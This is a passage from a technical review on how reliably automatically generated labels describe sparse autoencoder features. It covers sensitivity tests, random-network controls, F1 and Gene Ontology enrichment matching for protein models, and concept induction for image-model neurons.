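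Another way to expose a wrong label is to write new texts that fit it and see whether the feature fires. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Texts that a language model wrote from this label did not activate the feature well. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a similar case from Neuronpedia, where a feature that responds to the programming language Dart had a label about web development. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature at all.

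Both labels were too broad. The problem can also lie in the feature, which may fire on only some of the inputs that share its pattern. SAE training can cause this. For example, a general mathematics feature may not fire on a passage about algebra if a more specific algebra feature fires instead.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two explanations by leaving the label out. They collected 15 short texts on which a feature fired and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires. This is close to recall, with the original texts defining the concept. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the feature less likely to fire on the new texts, apparently because some labels were too general.

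Most features had high sensitivity, but a high auto-interpretability score did not guarantee it. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. These sensitivities are rough estimates because each is based on only ten texts. A feature that fires on 70% of such texts on average has about a 15% chance of a measured sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Chance could therefore explain some of the 82 low values, but few, if any, of the 23 lowest.

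The result would be weak evidence if the generated texts were poor imitations of a feature's real examples. To check this, annotators, including at least one author, compared texts with those examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. A specialist would have to make this comparison for clinical notes, since a generated note could read well and still describe a different disease.

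Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. Larger SAEs are attractive in medicine because they have room for more specific concepts, but each feature may cover its concept less completely. The study left out features with fewer than 15 activations in two million tokens, so its results don't cover the rarest ones, which probably include those for many unusual diagnoses.

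Low sensitivity is a serious fault for someone using the embolism feature to find patients, even if the label is otherwise right. The feature would miss patients, and reading the notes it fires on would never reveal which ones it missed.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A score should also drop when the model has learned nothing for a label to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on versions of the same models with random weights. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

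In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Scores fell to near chance in a control where each word received a new random code every time it appeared, which shows that they were not high for everything.

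The control suggests an explanation. A random network still receives the same code each time a given word appears, and some trace of that code remains in its internal state, where an SAE can pick it out. In the random versions, one feature fired on "trainers" and another on "papers", and such features are easy to label and score.

A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the concepts in its labels. A random network that reads clinical notes might well have a feature for the word "embolism", and the label "pulmonary embolism" could score highly on it. To help show whether a trained network has learned more than the word, researchers could test it on notes that describe a clot in the lung without using the word, and on notes that use the word only to rule out the diagnosis.

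Despite this result, a label saying that a feature fires on "papers" can still be true. Heap and colleagues also found a difference between SAE features from trained and random networks that the average score did not show. They measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different words. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some features had both a wide spread and a high score. Features from the random networks tended to fire on only one word or a few.

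Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. These SAEs averaged 0.87 on auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a simulation with known features, some much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all from the most common. If real SAEs behave like this, a set of labels could score well and still omit most rare diseases.

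Medical studies can include a random network with little extra effort. Wesp and colleagues included one when they measured how consistently a feature's top images showed the same organs. The random network scored 0.04 to 0.20 across SAE settings, compared with 0.36 to 0.71 for the better of the two trained models and 0.04 to 0.39 for the other. However, they left it out of the five-way test because it lacked semantic structure, so the 83 and 70 correct descriptions can only be compared with guessing. Matches to an ontology need separate null controls, which a later section covers.

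### Finding the cause of a low score

A low score may mean that the feature responds to nothing coherent, that the label misses what the feature responds to, or that the scorer misread a good label. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that helps researchers tell a bad feature from a bad label and offers some clues about scorer errors.

They applied it to 16,384 features of the language model Gemma 2 9B. Three language models each wrote a label for every feature, and each label received fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. The researcher begins by comparing pairs of similar features. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked right on its own, and only the comparison showed that the SAE had divided the words arbitrarily, which is a fault in the features.

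For the remaining features, the researcher reads 20 examples from the whole activation range, looks for a pattern and checks whether the three labels mention it. If the labels leave out a clear pattern of spelling or subject, they are at fault. If the examples have no visible pattern and the labels disagree, the feature is probably incoherent. A small classifier then extends these judgments to features that nobody has inspected.

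*DECODE* has no category for a faulty scorer. Fuzzing and detection both used Llama, while the embedding score used a separate encoder. If a label scores badly only on fuzzing and detection, the problem might be with Llama. This is weak evidence, because these scores often disagree for other reasons.

Three interpretability researchers tried the tool, and each ended up with about 45% of the features in the incoherent category. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one author had labeled with help from a language model. Sorting by scores alone found only 10% of the incoherent features and classed 58% of them as well explained, while the researchers using the tool found 67 to 87%. But across all five categories, each researcher's results were only slightly better than the scores (an average F1 of 0.37 to 0.41, compared with 0.36). F1 was 0.60 to 0.65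 for features the researchers had inspected themselves but only 0.23 to 0.29 for those left to the classifier, so the method is more useful for examining one doubtful label than for sorting thousands.

Testing the scorer requires inputs with known answers. Puri and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4o on rating how strongly a text expresses a concept. When GPT-4o rated the concept clearly present, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched that rating 93% of the time and a 3-billion-parameter one 70%. When GPT-4o rated it partly present, no model matched even half the time. GPT-4o is also a language model, so in medicine it would be better to have a specialist sort the test notes, as the previous section suggested. If the feature fires on the notes the specialist picks but the scorer picks different ones, the scorer's error caused the low score and the label can stay.

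## Matching features to curated biological databases and the Gene Ontology

In molecular biology, curators have tagged large numbers of genes and proteins by hand, so a researcher can test a feature's label against their records instead of a language model's judgment. One test treats the feature as a detector and measures how well it picks out a tagged concept. The other, the enrichment test Kendiukhov used, looks for tags shared by the feature's top genes or proteins. Papers may report either result as a percentage of "annotated" features, although the first test is much harder to pass.

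### Scoring a feature as a detector

Most studies of the first kind use protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and these models learn by predicting hidden residues from the rest of the chain. Swiss-Prot, the manually curated part of the protein database UniProt, records which residues belong to regions such as binding sites and domains (sections of the protein with their own structure or function). Each residue therefore has an activation and a set of tags, and F1 can measure how well the two match.

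*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) introduced the method that most later studies follow. *Nature Methods* published the paper in 2025, but the details here come from the preprint. Simon and Zou trained an SAE on each of the six layers of ESM-2-8M, a small protein model, turning 320 numbers per residue into 10,240 features. They then compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts on 50,000 proteins.

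Calculating F1 requires a threshold above which a feature counts as firing. Simon and Zou rescaled each feature so that its highest activation was 1, tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and kept the one with the best F1 for each feature-concept pair. The threshold can change what a label means. Suppose a feature is above 0 on 1,000 residues, 150 of them in zinc fingers, and above 0.8 on 100 residues, 95 of them in zinc fingers. The label "zinc finger" then has a precision of 0.15 at the first threshold and 0.95 at the second. It fits the strongest activations but not most of the others, so readers need to know which threshold produced the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025), which compares features of a DNA model with the sites where regulatory proteins bind, uses a threshold of 0.15 throughout. A fixed threshold makes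 scores easier to compare but can miss features that are specific only at high activations.

A second difficulty is that Swiss-Prot often tags much longer stretches than a feature responds to. One InterPLM feature fires on two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of residues long. It fired on nothing else in the 45 such proteins tested, so its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count recall by domain:

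precision = activated residues with the tag / all activated residues

recall = tagged domains with at least one activated residue / all tagged domains

The feature hits every domain, so its recall and F1 both rise to 1.

This is reasonable if the question is whether the feature detects the domain, but it means that F1 no longer penalises a label for covering far more residues than the feature responds to. That penalty was one reason to use F1. In one group of InterPLM features related to kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules), three fire on different parts of the same binding site. The label "kinase" would be true of all three but would not distinguish them, as with the duplicate labels that McCann found in language models.

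Searching through so many pairs also produces some good scores by luck. Testing 10,240 features against 433 concepts at five thresholds gives about 22 million scores per layer, and some concepts have barely more than ten tagged domains. Simon and Zou split the proteins into two halves, found the pairs with an F1 above 0.5 in the first half, and counted only those that also exceeded 0.5 in the second. They had used part of the first half to choose among the SAEs they trained for each layer, so checking pairs on the second half guards against luck in that choice too. But they don't mention keeping related proteins in the same half. A feature could therefore pass by firing on close relatives of the proteins used to find its label, so splitting by groups of similar sequences would be a stricter test.

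### What an F1 above 0.5 allows

A cut-off of 0.5 is fairly lenient. A feature that hits every tagged domain passes with any precision above one third, so almost two thirds of the residues it fires on can lie outside the concept.

InterPLM describes three features that all match "TBDR beta-barrel", a barrel-shaped structure in proteins that carry nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. One has an F1 of 0.998 and fires almost only on these barrels. The other two, at 0.793 and 0.611, respond to beta barrels more generally. If their recall were perfect, their precision would be about 0.66 and 0.44. All three pass, but the label is right only for the first. A broader term such as "beta barrel" would suit the other two better, if the database has a tag for it.

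F1 also depends on how common a concept is. Let π be the share of residues that carry the concept, r the recall (counted by residue here), and f the share of other residues on which the feature fires by mistake. Then

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

A feature with recall r = 0.8 and false positive rate f = 0.001 has a precision of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.84 if its concept covers 1% of residues. If the concept covers 0.05%, precision drops to 0.29 and F1 to 0.42, so an equally sensitive and selective feature fails because its concept is rare.

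*Steering LLMs?* (2026), which matches features of language models to labels in a dataset, uses a calibrated F1 for this reason. Calibration replaces π with the same reference value for every concept, so that scores for rare and common concepts are comparable. Calibration doesn't make the feature more useful for finding the rare concept, because about 71% of the feature's activations in the example would still be mistakes. A reference value of one half would also bring back the balanced test's bias toward broad labels. Plain F1 is better for judging whether a single label is reliable, while calibrated F1 is better for judging whether a model represents rare concepts as well as common ones.

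### Testing the top genes for enrichment

Suppose 4 of a feature's 20 top genes carry a particular Gene Ontology term. This overlap is more surprising if few genes carry the term overall.

Let N be the number of genes in the background (all those that could have been on the list), K the number of these with the term, n the length of the list and k the number of listed genes with the term. If the list were a random draw, the chance of finding k or more would be

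P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(K, i) · C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed from i = k to the smaller of n and K

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible lists that contain exactly i genes with the term. This is the hypergeometric distribution, and the resulting probability is the p-value.

If 200 of 20,000 genes carry the term, a random list of 20 genes would contain 0.2 genes with the term on average. The chance of 4 or more is about 0.00004. Finding that many would be strong evidence if the researcher had picked the term beforehand, but software usually tests every term in the database and reports the best matches. With 5,000 terms of this size, a feature with no real connection to any of them would have about 5,000 × 0.00004 = 0.2 matches this strong, and a thousand such features would have about 200 in total.

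The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported matches that are false. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, software sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i for which

p(i) ≤ (i / m) · q

It then accepts every term up to that rank. With m = 5,000 and q = 0.05, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.00001 to pass on its own, so our term fails. It would pass if it were fifth on the list, where the limit is 0.00005. Gene Ontology terms overlap heavily, so closely related terms can easily reach significance together, and five accepted terms may all reflect the same four or five genes.

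Correcting each feature separately also leaves some false labels. A feature with no real match still has up to a 5% chance of getting at least one, so about 500 of 10,000 such features could be falsely labeled. Researchers who report the share of features with at least one enriched term should therefore also correct across features, or measure how often meaningless features get an enriched term.

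### Choosing the background

The calculation so far assumes that any of the 20,000 genes could have been on the list. That is usually false for a model of gene activity in single cells, because each cell has only some of its genes switched on, and the others can't be among those that activate the feature most. If most of the genes with the term are switched on in the cells studied, they will appear often on any list from those cells, whatever the feature responds to.

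The table repeats the example for smaller backgrounds of expressed (switched-on) genes, still with 4 matching genes out of 20. The last column gives the number of matching genes the term would need to pass the correction on its own.

| Background | Genes with the term | Expected on the list | Chance of 4 or more | False hits in 5,000 such terms | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 genes | 200 | 0.2 | 0.00004 | 0.2 | 5 |
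| 10,000 expressed genes | 200 | 0.4 | 0.0006 | 3 | 6 |
| 5,000 expressed genes | 150 | 0.6 | 0.0026 | 13 | 7 |

The p-value in the last row is about 60 times as large as in the first, even though the feature is the same. Readers therefore can't judge a study's p-values unless the study states its background.

Cell biologists face the same choice of background. *HCR-Proxy resolves site-specific proximal RNA microenvironments at subcompartmental resolution* tests whether a set of proteins is enriched for those found in the nucleolus, a compartment inside the cell nucleus. It uses only known nuclear proteins as the background. If the background were all proteins, almost any sample from the nucleus would look enriched for nucleolar proteins.

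### Why a significant match can be a poor label

Enrichment shows that a term appears in a gene list more often than chance would predict, but not that the term describes the feature. In the example, only 4 of the 20 top genes carry the term, compared with 200 genes overall. If the 20 genes are treated as the inputs on which the feature fires, the F1 is 2 × 4 / (20 + 200), or about 0.04. A term can therefore be highly significant and still fall far below the InterPLM cut-off, so Kendiukhov's 52.4% for Geneformer can't be compared with the much lower percentages from studies that use F1.

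Minimum effect sizes help with this. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) starts from protein regions with a given property, rather than from a feature, and tests which of 16,384 features fire on them unusually often. A feature must pass a false discovery rate of 0.001, fire in at least 5% of the regions with the property, and have a natural log odds ratio above 1, meaning its odds of firing there are more than 2.7 times as high. The study also drops features that mostly peak within two residues of the end of a region, since these probably respond to where the researchers cut the sequence. A significance test would not catch this artifact, because the cut ends recur throughout the data.

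Counting enriched terms can also mislead. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* reports 134 enriched Gene Ontology terms for the features that respond most to structural input in the protein model ESM-3, and 29 for those that don't depend on it. A protein annotated with a specific term also receives the broader terms above it, so some of the difference could come from long chains of related terms in the first group. Keeping only the most specific term in each chain would give a fairer comparison.

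The same inheritance matters for the main study of Gene Ontology terms, *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (*PNAS*, 2025). Gujral, Bafna and colleagues trained SAEs on two kinds of internal state from ESM-2, one for each residue and one for the whole protein. The whole-protein state is the natural choice for matching Gene Ontology terms. They found many features tightly associated with terms at every level of the hierarchy, and features were more interpretable than ESM-2's neurons in every SAE they trained. A match to a broad term near the top is easier to get and less informative than a match to a specific enzyme activity, so the level of each match matters as much as the number of matches.

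### How much of a model the databases cover

Less than 20% of InterPLM's features matched Swiss-Prot concepts across the layers. Simon and Zou report 2,548 features with strong matches in the best layer, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. The SAE features covered 143 concepts and the neurons 15, while a copy of the model with shuffled weights produced no matches. The 2,548 features would be a quarter of a layer's 10,240, which seems inconsistent with "less than 20%" unless that percentage is an average over layers or the 2,548 counts some features twice. Double counting is possible because the methods section describes counting pairs of features and concepts.

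Coverage improves with the size of the protein model. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) applied InterPLM's scoring to SAEs trained on the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 and on the 8-million-parameter version that Simon and Zou had used. They tried two SAE designs on each model, with 20,480 features per SAE. In the large model, both designs found a feature with an F1 above 0.5 for 233 of 476 concepts (49%). In the small model, they found one for 72 and 95 concepts. The gain was mostly in domains. For one of the designs, the number of domains with a matching feature rose from 72 to 195 out of 256, while the number of short motifs rose only from 3 to 5 out of 37. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because firing counts as correct on hundreds of residues in a long domain but on only a few in a motif.

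These percentages measure how many concepts match a feature, not how many features match a concept. The 233 concepts came from at most 2,677 matching pairs, so no more than 13% of the large model's 20,480 features can have had a match. The percentage of concepts matched is relevant to someone who wants to know whether the model represents zinc fingers. But someone trying to identify a feature that affects a prediction will usually find no match.

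Most features remain unlabeled even when they are compared with thousands of concepts. *RumiFold* (2026), which trains a language model to predict how proteins fold, compares the model's features with 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins. It accepts a label only if the match beats what an untrained SAE achieves on held-out proteins. Under this rule, 13.7% of features have a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained SAE. Most of the labeled features detect a protein family or domain and fire on only a few residues of each member. Of 69 concepts for active sites, where an enzyme's reaction takes place, 19 had their own feature.

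Gaps in the database can also lower these figures. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) used the internal state of Boltz-1, a structure-prediction model, to predict which residues lie in a helix. The predictions had an F1 of 0.41 when scored against Swiss-Prot, which tags helices only where experiments have found them, and 0.85 when scored against a program that labels every residue from the protein's three-dimensional structure.

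### Using more than one database

*Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) addresses the gaps with a pipeline that combines three kinds of evidence. The pipeline compares features with more than 20 annotation sources, including hierarchical codes that allow a match at a broad or a specific level. It aligns the three-dimensional structures around the places where a feature activates to check whether those structures have the same shape. It also uses a language model to write a description of the feature.

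The structural comparison is the most valuable addition because it can support a feature that no curator has a name for. Only 615 of 10,240 features (6%) fired on consistently similar structures in unannotated proteins from environmental samples, but these proteins were new to the databases, and the features linked at least 8,077 of them to proteins that biologists have already characterised. Such links are good leads, but they aren't enough to label a feature because proteins with similar structures can have different functions.

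The pipeline also flagged at least 491 missing entries in CATH, a classification of protein structures, where a protein has the recognisable structure but not the corresponding tag. InterPLM had found similar cases one at a time. One of its features fires on a particular residue in the Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activate this feature are tagged with the motif in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, records a Nudix motif in the remaining protein, but this confirms only that the motif is somewhere in the chain. These missing tags make a correct feature look slightly less precise than it is.

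A public review of the InterPLM preprint on PREreview asks whether BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have supplied the missing tag, or whether TrEMBL, the automatically annotated part of UniProt, already had it. If so, the discovery is still evidence that the label is right, but the feature adds little for a biologist annotating proteins. Silberg and colleagues' structural comparisons are likely to be most useful where sequences have diverged too far for BLAST to match them.

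Some features concern properties that these databases were not built to record. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) studied a version of ESM-2 trained to predict how much heat small antibody fragments can withstand. They interpreted its features by examining the activating residues on predicted structures, but several of the 20 most influential features remained hard to interpret. To check the features' predictions, they ran physics simulations of nine mutations, and stability changed in the predicted direction for eight of them. This supports the positions that the features identified, but not any particular label for the features.

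Laboratory data can also test features that already have a database match. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examines mutations that reduce a matched feature's activation. The more positions at which a mutation reduced it, the more function the protein lost in experiments. Matched features therefore carry information about function that doesn't depend on the database tags. But a badly disruptive mutation might turn off many features at once, so the result is weaker evidence that a specific label, such as "ATP binding site", is right for any one of them.

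### Can a database match validate a written description?

Language models can describe the features that databases leave unlabeled. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features in an SAE for ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. Complete coverage is not evidence of accuracy, and it would be convenient if we could use the minority of features with a database match to judge how far to trust the other descriptions.

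In InterPLM, Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 randomly selected features. For each feature, Claude received the Swiss-Prot records of about 40 proteins, with the feature's highest activation in each and the residues where it fired. Claude then used its description and the records of other proteins to predict the feature's highest activation in each of those proteins. The median correlation between predicted and true values was 0.72. Across features, this correlation had almost no relation to how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (r = 0.11), with match quality accounting for about 1% of the variation in how well the descriptions predicted activations (r² = 0.012).

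For example, the barrel detector with an F1 of 0.998 matches a database concept almost perfectly, but its description scored 0.73, which is about average. Another feature fires on enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules and matches no Swiss-Prot concept, yet its description scored 0.80.

Simon and Zou conclude that a language model can describe many features well whether or not the database has a category for them. That is a fair reading, but less encouraging explanations could account for part of the result. More than 80% of features have no good match, so most database scores are low and of little use for separating good descriptions from bad ones. Each description's score is also noisy, since it comes from only a few dozen proteins. Finally, F1 depends on which residues a feature fires on, while Claude predicted only one number per protein, so a description could score well even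 if it named the wrong part of the molecule.

The barrel detector may be an example of this. Its database label names the whole barrel, while Claude's description refers to the loops outside the cell where the protein binds nutrients. If the tagged domain includes those loops, both labels can be true, but neither score would show which is better. A structural biologist could decide by checking which residues activate the feature.

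The two checks are not independent, despite their low correlation. Claude had the Swiss-Prot records, including protein names, families, free text about function and some Gene Ontology terms, both when it wrote descriptions and when it tested them. A mistake in a record could therefore affect the description, its score and the database match together. *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, from MIT News, describes a similar arrangement in a study by Gujral and colleagues, in which Claude compared features with what was already known about each protein. In an interview reported in Lius's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, James Fraser, a biophysicist who was not involved in that study, objected to the layers of automation, saying, "We've got AI interpreting AI."

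A better use of the matched features would be to compare the explainer's descriptions with the database terms. A researcher could hide the Swiss-Prot tags and free text from the explainer and have it describe features with a high F1 from sequences and structures alone. A biologist who hasn't seen the scores could then judge whether each description means the same as the database term. The share that agree would estimate how often the explainer gets the biology right, but only for well-studied concepts. An explainer is likely to do worse on features that no curator has described.

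## Building labels from an ontology, and whether this makes them more reliable

Researchers can use an ontology to create labels as well as to check them. A program can search the ontology for the term that best describes a feature, or researchers can use the ontology during training to shape the features. Both approaches tie labels or features to a field's categories, but neither guarantees that the labels are right.

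### Concept induction

Concept induction is a search for a formal description that fits one group of examples and excludes another. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied it to neurons in an image-recognition network. The method starts with a positive set P of inputs on which a neuron fires strongly, a negative set N of inputs on which it fires weakly or not at all, and a background ontology K. Tags link the inputs to the ontology, so a photograph tagged "door" counts as an example of the class "door". A reasoner, which is a program that draws logical conclusions from K, then looks for a class expression E such that

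K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P

K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies". A class expression can be a single term or a combination, such as "footboard and chain".

Suppose a feature fires on two chest X-rays, one tagged "pneumonia" and one tagged "lung cancer", but not on a third tagged "rib fracture". In a five-term ontology, pneumonia and lung cancer are kinds of lung disease, and lung disease and rib fracture are kinds of abnormality.

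| Candidate label | Fits X-ray 1 (fires) | Fits X-ray 2 (fires) | Fits X-ray 3 (does not fire) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormality | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2/3 |
| Lung disease | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Pneumonia | Yes | No | No | 2/3 |
| Lung cancer | No | Yes | No | 2/3 |
| Rib fracture | No | No | Yes | 0 |

Only "lung disease" meets both conditions. None of the X-rays has that tag, so the reasoner infers it from the "is a" links. Anyone can retrace that inference. A language model might well give the same answer, but its reasoning would be harder to check.

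The second condition requires only that K does not imply that X-ray 3 shows lung disease. If the patient has pneumonia and nobody tagged it, the reasoner will still return "lung disease", even though the feature did not activate on a case of it.

Real data rarely allow a perfect solution, so the reasoner ranks candidates by coverage:

coverage(E) = (inputs in P that E fits + inputs in N that E does not fit) / all inputs in P and N

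Coverage is the same as accuracy, which did badly in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests when concepts were rare. With 10 positive and 990 negative inputs, an expression that matches none of them has a coverage of 0.99.

### Testing the labels on new images

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) report the fullest results in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*. They trained a network to sort photographs from ADE20K, a collection with detailed object tags, into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, highways and skyscrapers, and it classified about 86% of validation images correctly. They then labeled the 64 neurons of a late layer, using 1,370 photographs and a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. For each neuron, they put a photograph in P if it produced at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, and in N if it produced at most 20%.

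Fifty of the neurons fired on at least one photograph and received a label. To test the labels, the researchers searched Google Images for each one and ran most of the results through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron. They confirmed only 20 of the 50, although all 50 had a coverage of at least 0.96. The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of its 87 new images activated the neuron. The reasoner can easily find an expression that fits by luck, because it has so many classes to choose from and so few positive images to fit.

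"Crosswalk" was one of the better labels. Its neuron fired on 89% of crosswalk images and 29% of images retrieved for other labels. The researchers held back a fifth of the images for each confirmed label to use in a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the activations and checks whether those for the label's own images tend to be higher. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed at p < 0.05. The exception was "building", whose neuron fired on 81% of building images and 73% of the others.

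A label can pass both tests without being specific. The 80% rule measures only recall, and the U test requires only that activation tend to be stronger on the label's own images. The neuron labeled "central reservation" (the strip between two carriageways) fired on 85% of the other images, but it passed because its activation was on average twice as high on images of central reservations.

### The reasoner against two other methods

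Dalal and colleagues ran the same tests on two other kinds of label. The first came from CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to choose a name for each neuron from 20,000 common English words. GPT-4 generated the second kind from the object tags of the positive photographs and a smaller set of negative ones, naming what set the positive ones apart.

| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
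|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Different labels among these | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Neurons that also passed the U test | 19 | 8 | 25 |

The study concludes that concept induction did best, mainly because it produced the most distinct labels that held up, although GPT-4's labels held up for more neurons. Distinct labels help someone tell neurons apart only if the distinctions are real, which these tests can't show. Concept induction labeled neuron 3 "night table", CLIP-Dissect labeled it "dresser" and GPT-4 labeled it "bedroom". All three labels passed both tests, presumably because pictures of night tables and dressers often show bedrooms. Choosing between them would require images of night tables outside bedrooms and of bedrooms without night tables.

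The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the ontology. The prompt let GPT-4 name objects or a "general scenario", and most of its labels were scenes, such as "Street Scene" and "Kitchen". The network had learned to classify scenes, so neurons near its output probably respond to them. If the prompt had allowed only objects, GPT-4's labels might have been more like the reasoner's.

Dalal and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect each concept from all 64 activations together. Linear classifiers had a mean accuracy of 0.915 for the reasoner's concepts, 0.916 for CLIP-Dissect's and 0.876 for GPT-4's. These figures reflect what the whole layer encodes, so they are not evidence that any particular neuron has the right name.

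The basic result holds in other networks. In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler repeated the procedure on five sets of scenes and confirmed 15, 17, 15, 19 and 7 labels. The set with the most categories (50) had the fewest confirmed labels. In the second set, 10 of the 17 confirmed labels were "mountain", so an ontology doesn't prevent the duplicate labels that McCann found in language models.

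Retraining the network on the original ten scenes changed neuron 22's label from "skyscraper" to "bus and autobus". This doesn't necessarily mean the labelling is unreliable, because training starts from random weights and neuron 22 in one network need not correspond to neuron 22 in another. A fairer test of stability would keep the network fixed and repeat the labelling with different photographs.

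### How often a confirmed label misleads

Dalal and colleagues also gave each label an error margin, which is the percentage of images without the concept that still activate the neuron. They calculated it at several activation thresholds. For the neuron labeled "buffet", the margin was 12.4% at a threshold of 20% of the maximum activation.

To check the margins, they recruited crowd workers to mark which concepts appeared in 1,050 ADE20K photographs, because the existing tags were incomplete. At the 20% threshold, the error rate on these photographs stayed within the margin for 28 of 33 concepts. The exceptions included "buffet", at 25.8%, and "crosswalk", which rose from 6.8% to 16.4%. At the 60% threshold, where most margins were below 3%, the error rate stayed within the margin for only 15 of the 33. Error rates were lower overall on the new photographs in the study's statistical test,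 which pooled all thresholds (p < 0.001), but a user relying on one neuron needs the margin to hold for that neuron.

The margins are also easy to misread. The study interprets the buffet figure as meaning that at most about 12.4% of detections are wrong, but it is the share of non-buffet images that activate the neuron. As with balanced detection tests, the difference matters most for rare concepts. If 1% of photographs showed a buffet, more than 90% of the neuron's detections would be wrong even if it detected every buffet.

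Combining neurons reduces these errors. One of the four neurons with "skyscraper" in their labels fired on 55% of images without skyscrapers. All four fired together on only 13% of those images, but on 81% of images with skyscrapers. If a network spreads a concept over several neurons, the firing of any one of them will be a poor guide to whether the concept is present, even if its label is correct.

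### Which descriptions people prefer

In a separate experiment, Dalal and colleagues tested whether the reasoner's concepts make sense to people. They recruited 300 crowd workers and kept the answers of the 265 who passed attention checks. Each question showed two sets of eight photographs, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, and two lists of seven concepts meant to describe the difference, and workers chose the more accurate list. A list could come from people who had looked at the photographs, from GPT-4, or from the reasoner. GPT-4 and the reasoner had only the object tags.

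The workers preferred the human lists 83% of the time over the reasoner's and 69% of the time over GPT-4's. They preferred GPT-4's lists over the reasoner's lists 63% of the time. Results varied a good deal between scenes. For the bakeries, GPT-4's list beat even the human one, while the reasoner's list named objects in the pictures but did not identify the place. For a set of beauty salons, GPT-4 included "public transport", possibly because some of the tags mentioned trams. The reasoner's list beat GPT-4's for 12 of the 45 pairs of scenes.

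These lists described sets of photographs rather than neurons, so the experiment measures how well people think a description fits what they can see. Barua, in *Concept Induction Using LLMs*, suggests that concepts that work well for people may be less useful for describing what a neuron responds to. This is plausible but weakly supported. GPT-4 had fewer distinct confirmed labels than the reasoner, but its labels passed on more neurons.

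The preference may not hold for specialists either. Crowd workers can recognise a bakery, and a broad everyday word suits them, but a radiologist might prefer a precise technical term that a crowd worker would reject.

### Putting domain knowledge into training

Concept induction leaves the network's features as they are. An alternative is to train an SAE so that its features fit the vocabulary from the start. Liu, Lei and colleagues, in *ProtSAE*, did this for the largest version of the protein model ESM-2. They reserved one feature for each chosen Gene Ontology term and left the others free to represent anything. In simplified form, training minimises

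L = reconstruction error + tag prediction error + violations of the ontology's rules

The second term trains the feature reserved for "iron ion binding" to recognise proteins with that tag. The third uses the ontology's logical relations, including "is a" links. Removing the third term made the SAE worse at predicting protein functions and at reconstructing the model's internal state.

ProtSAE's best features matched 15 Gene Ontology terms better, by F1, than those of ordinary SAEs. It also predicted protein functions better, with a maximum F-measure per protein of 0.579, compared with 0.444 for the best ordinary SAE. A simple classifier trained directly on ESM-2's internal state scored 0.537. ProtSAE performed similarly to this classifier, which is the more informative comparison because both were trained on the tags and the ordinary SAEs were not.

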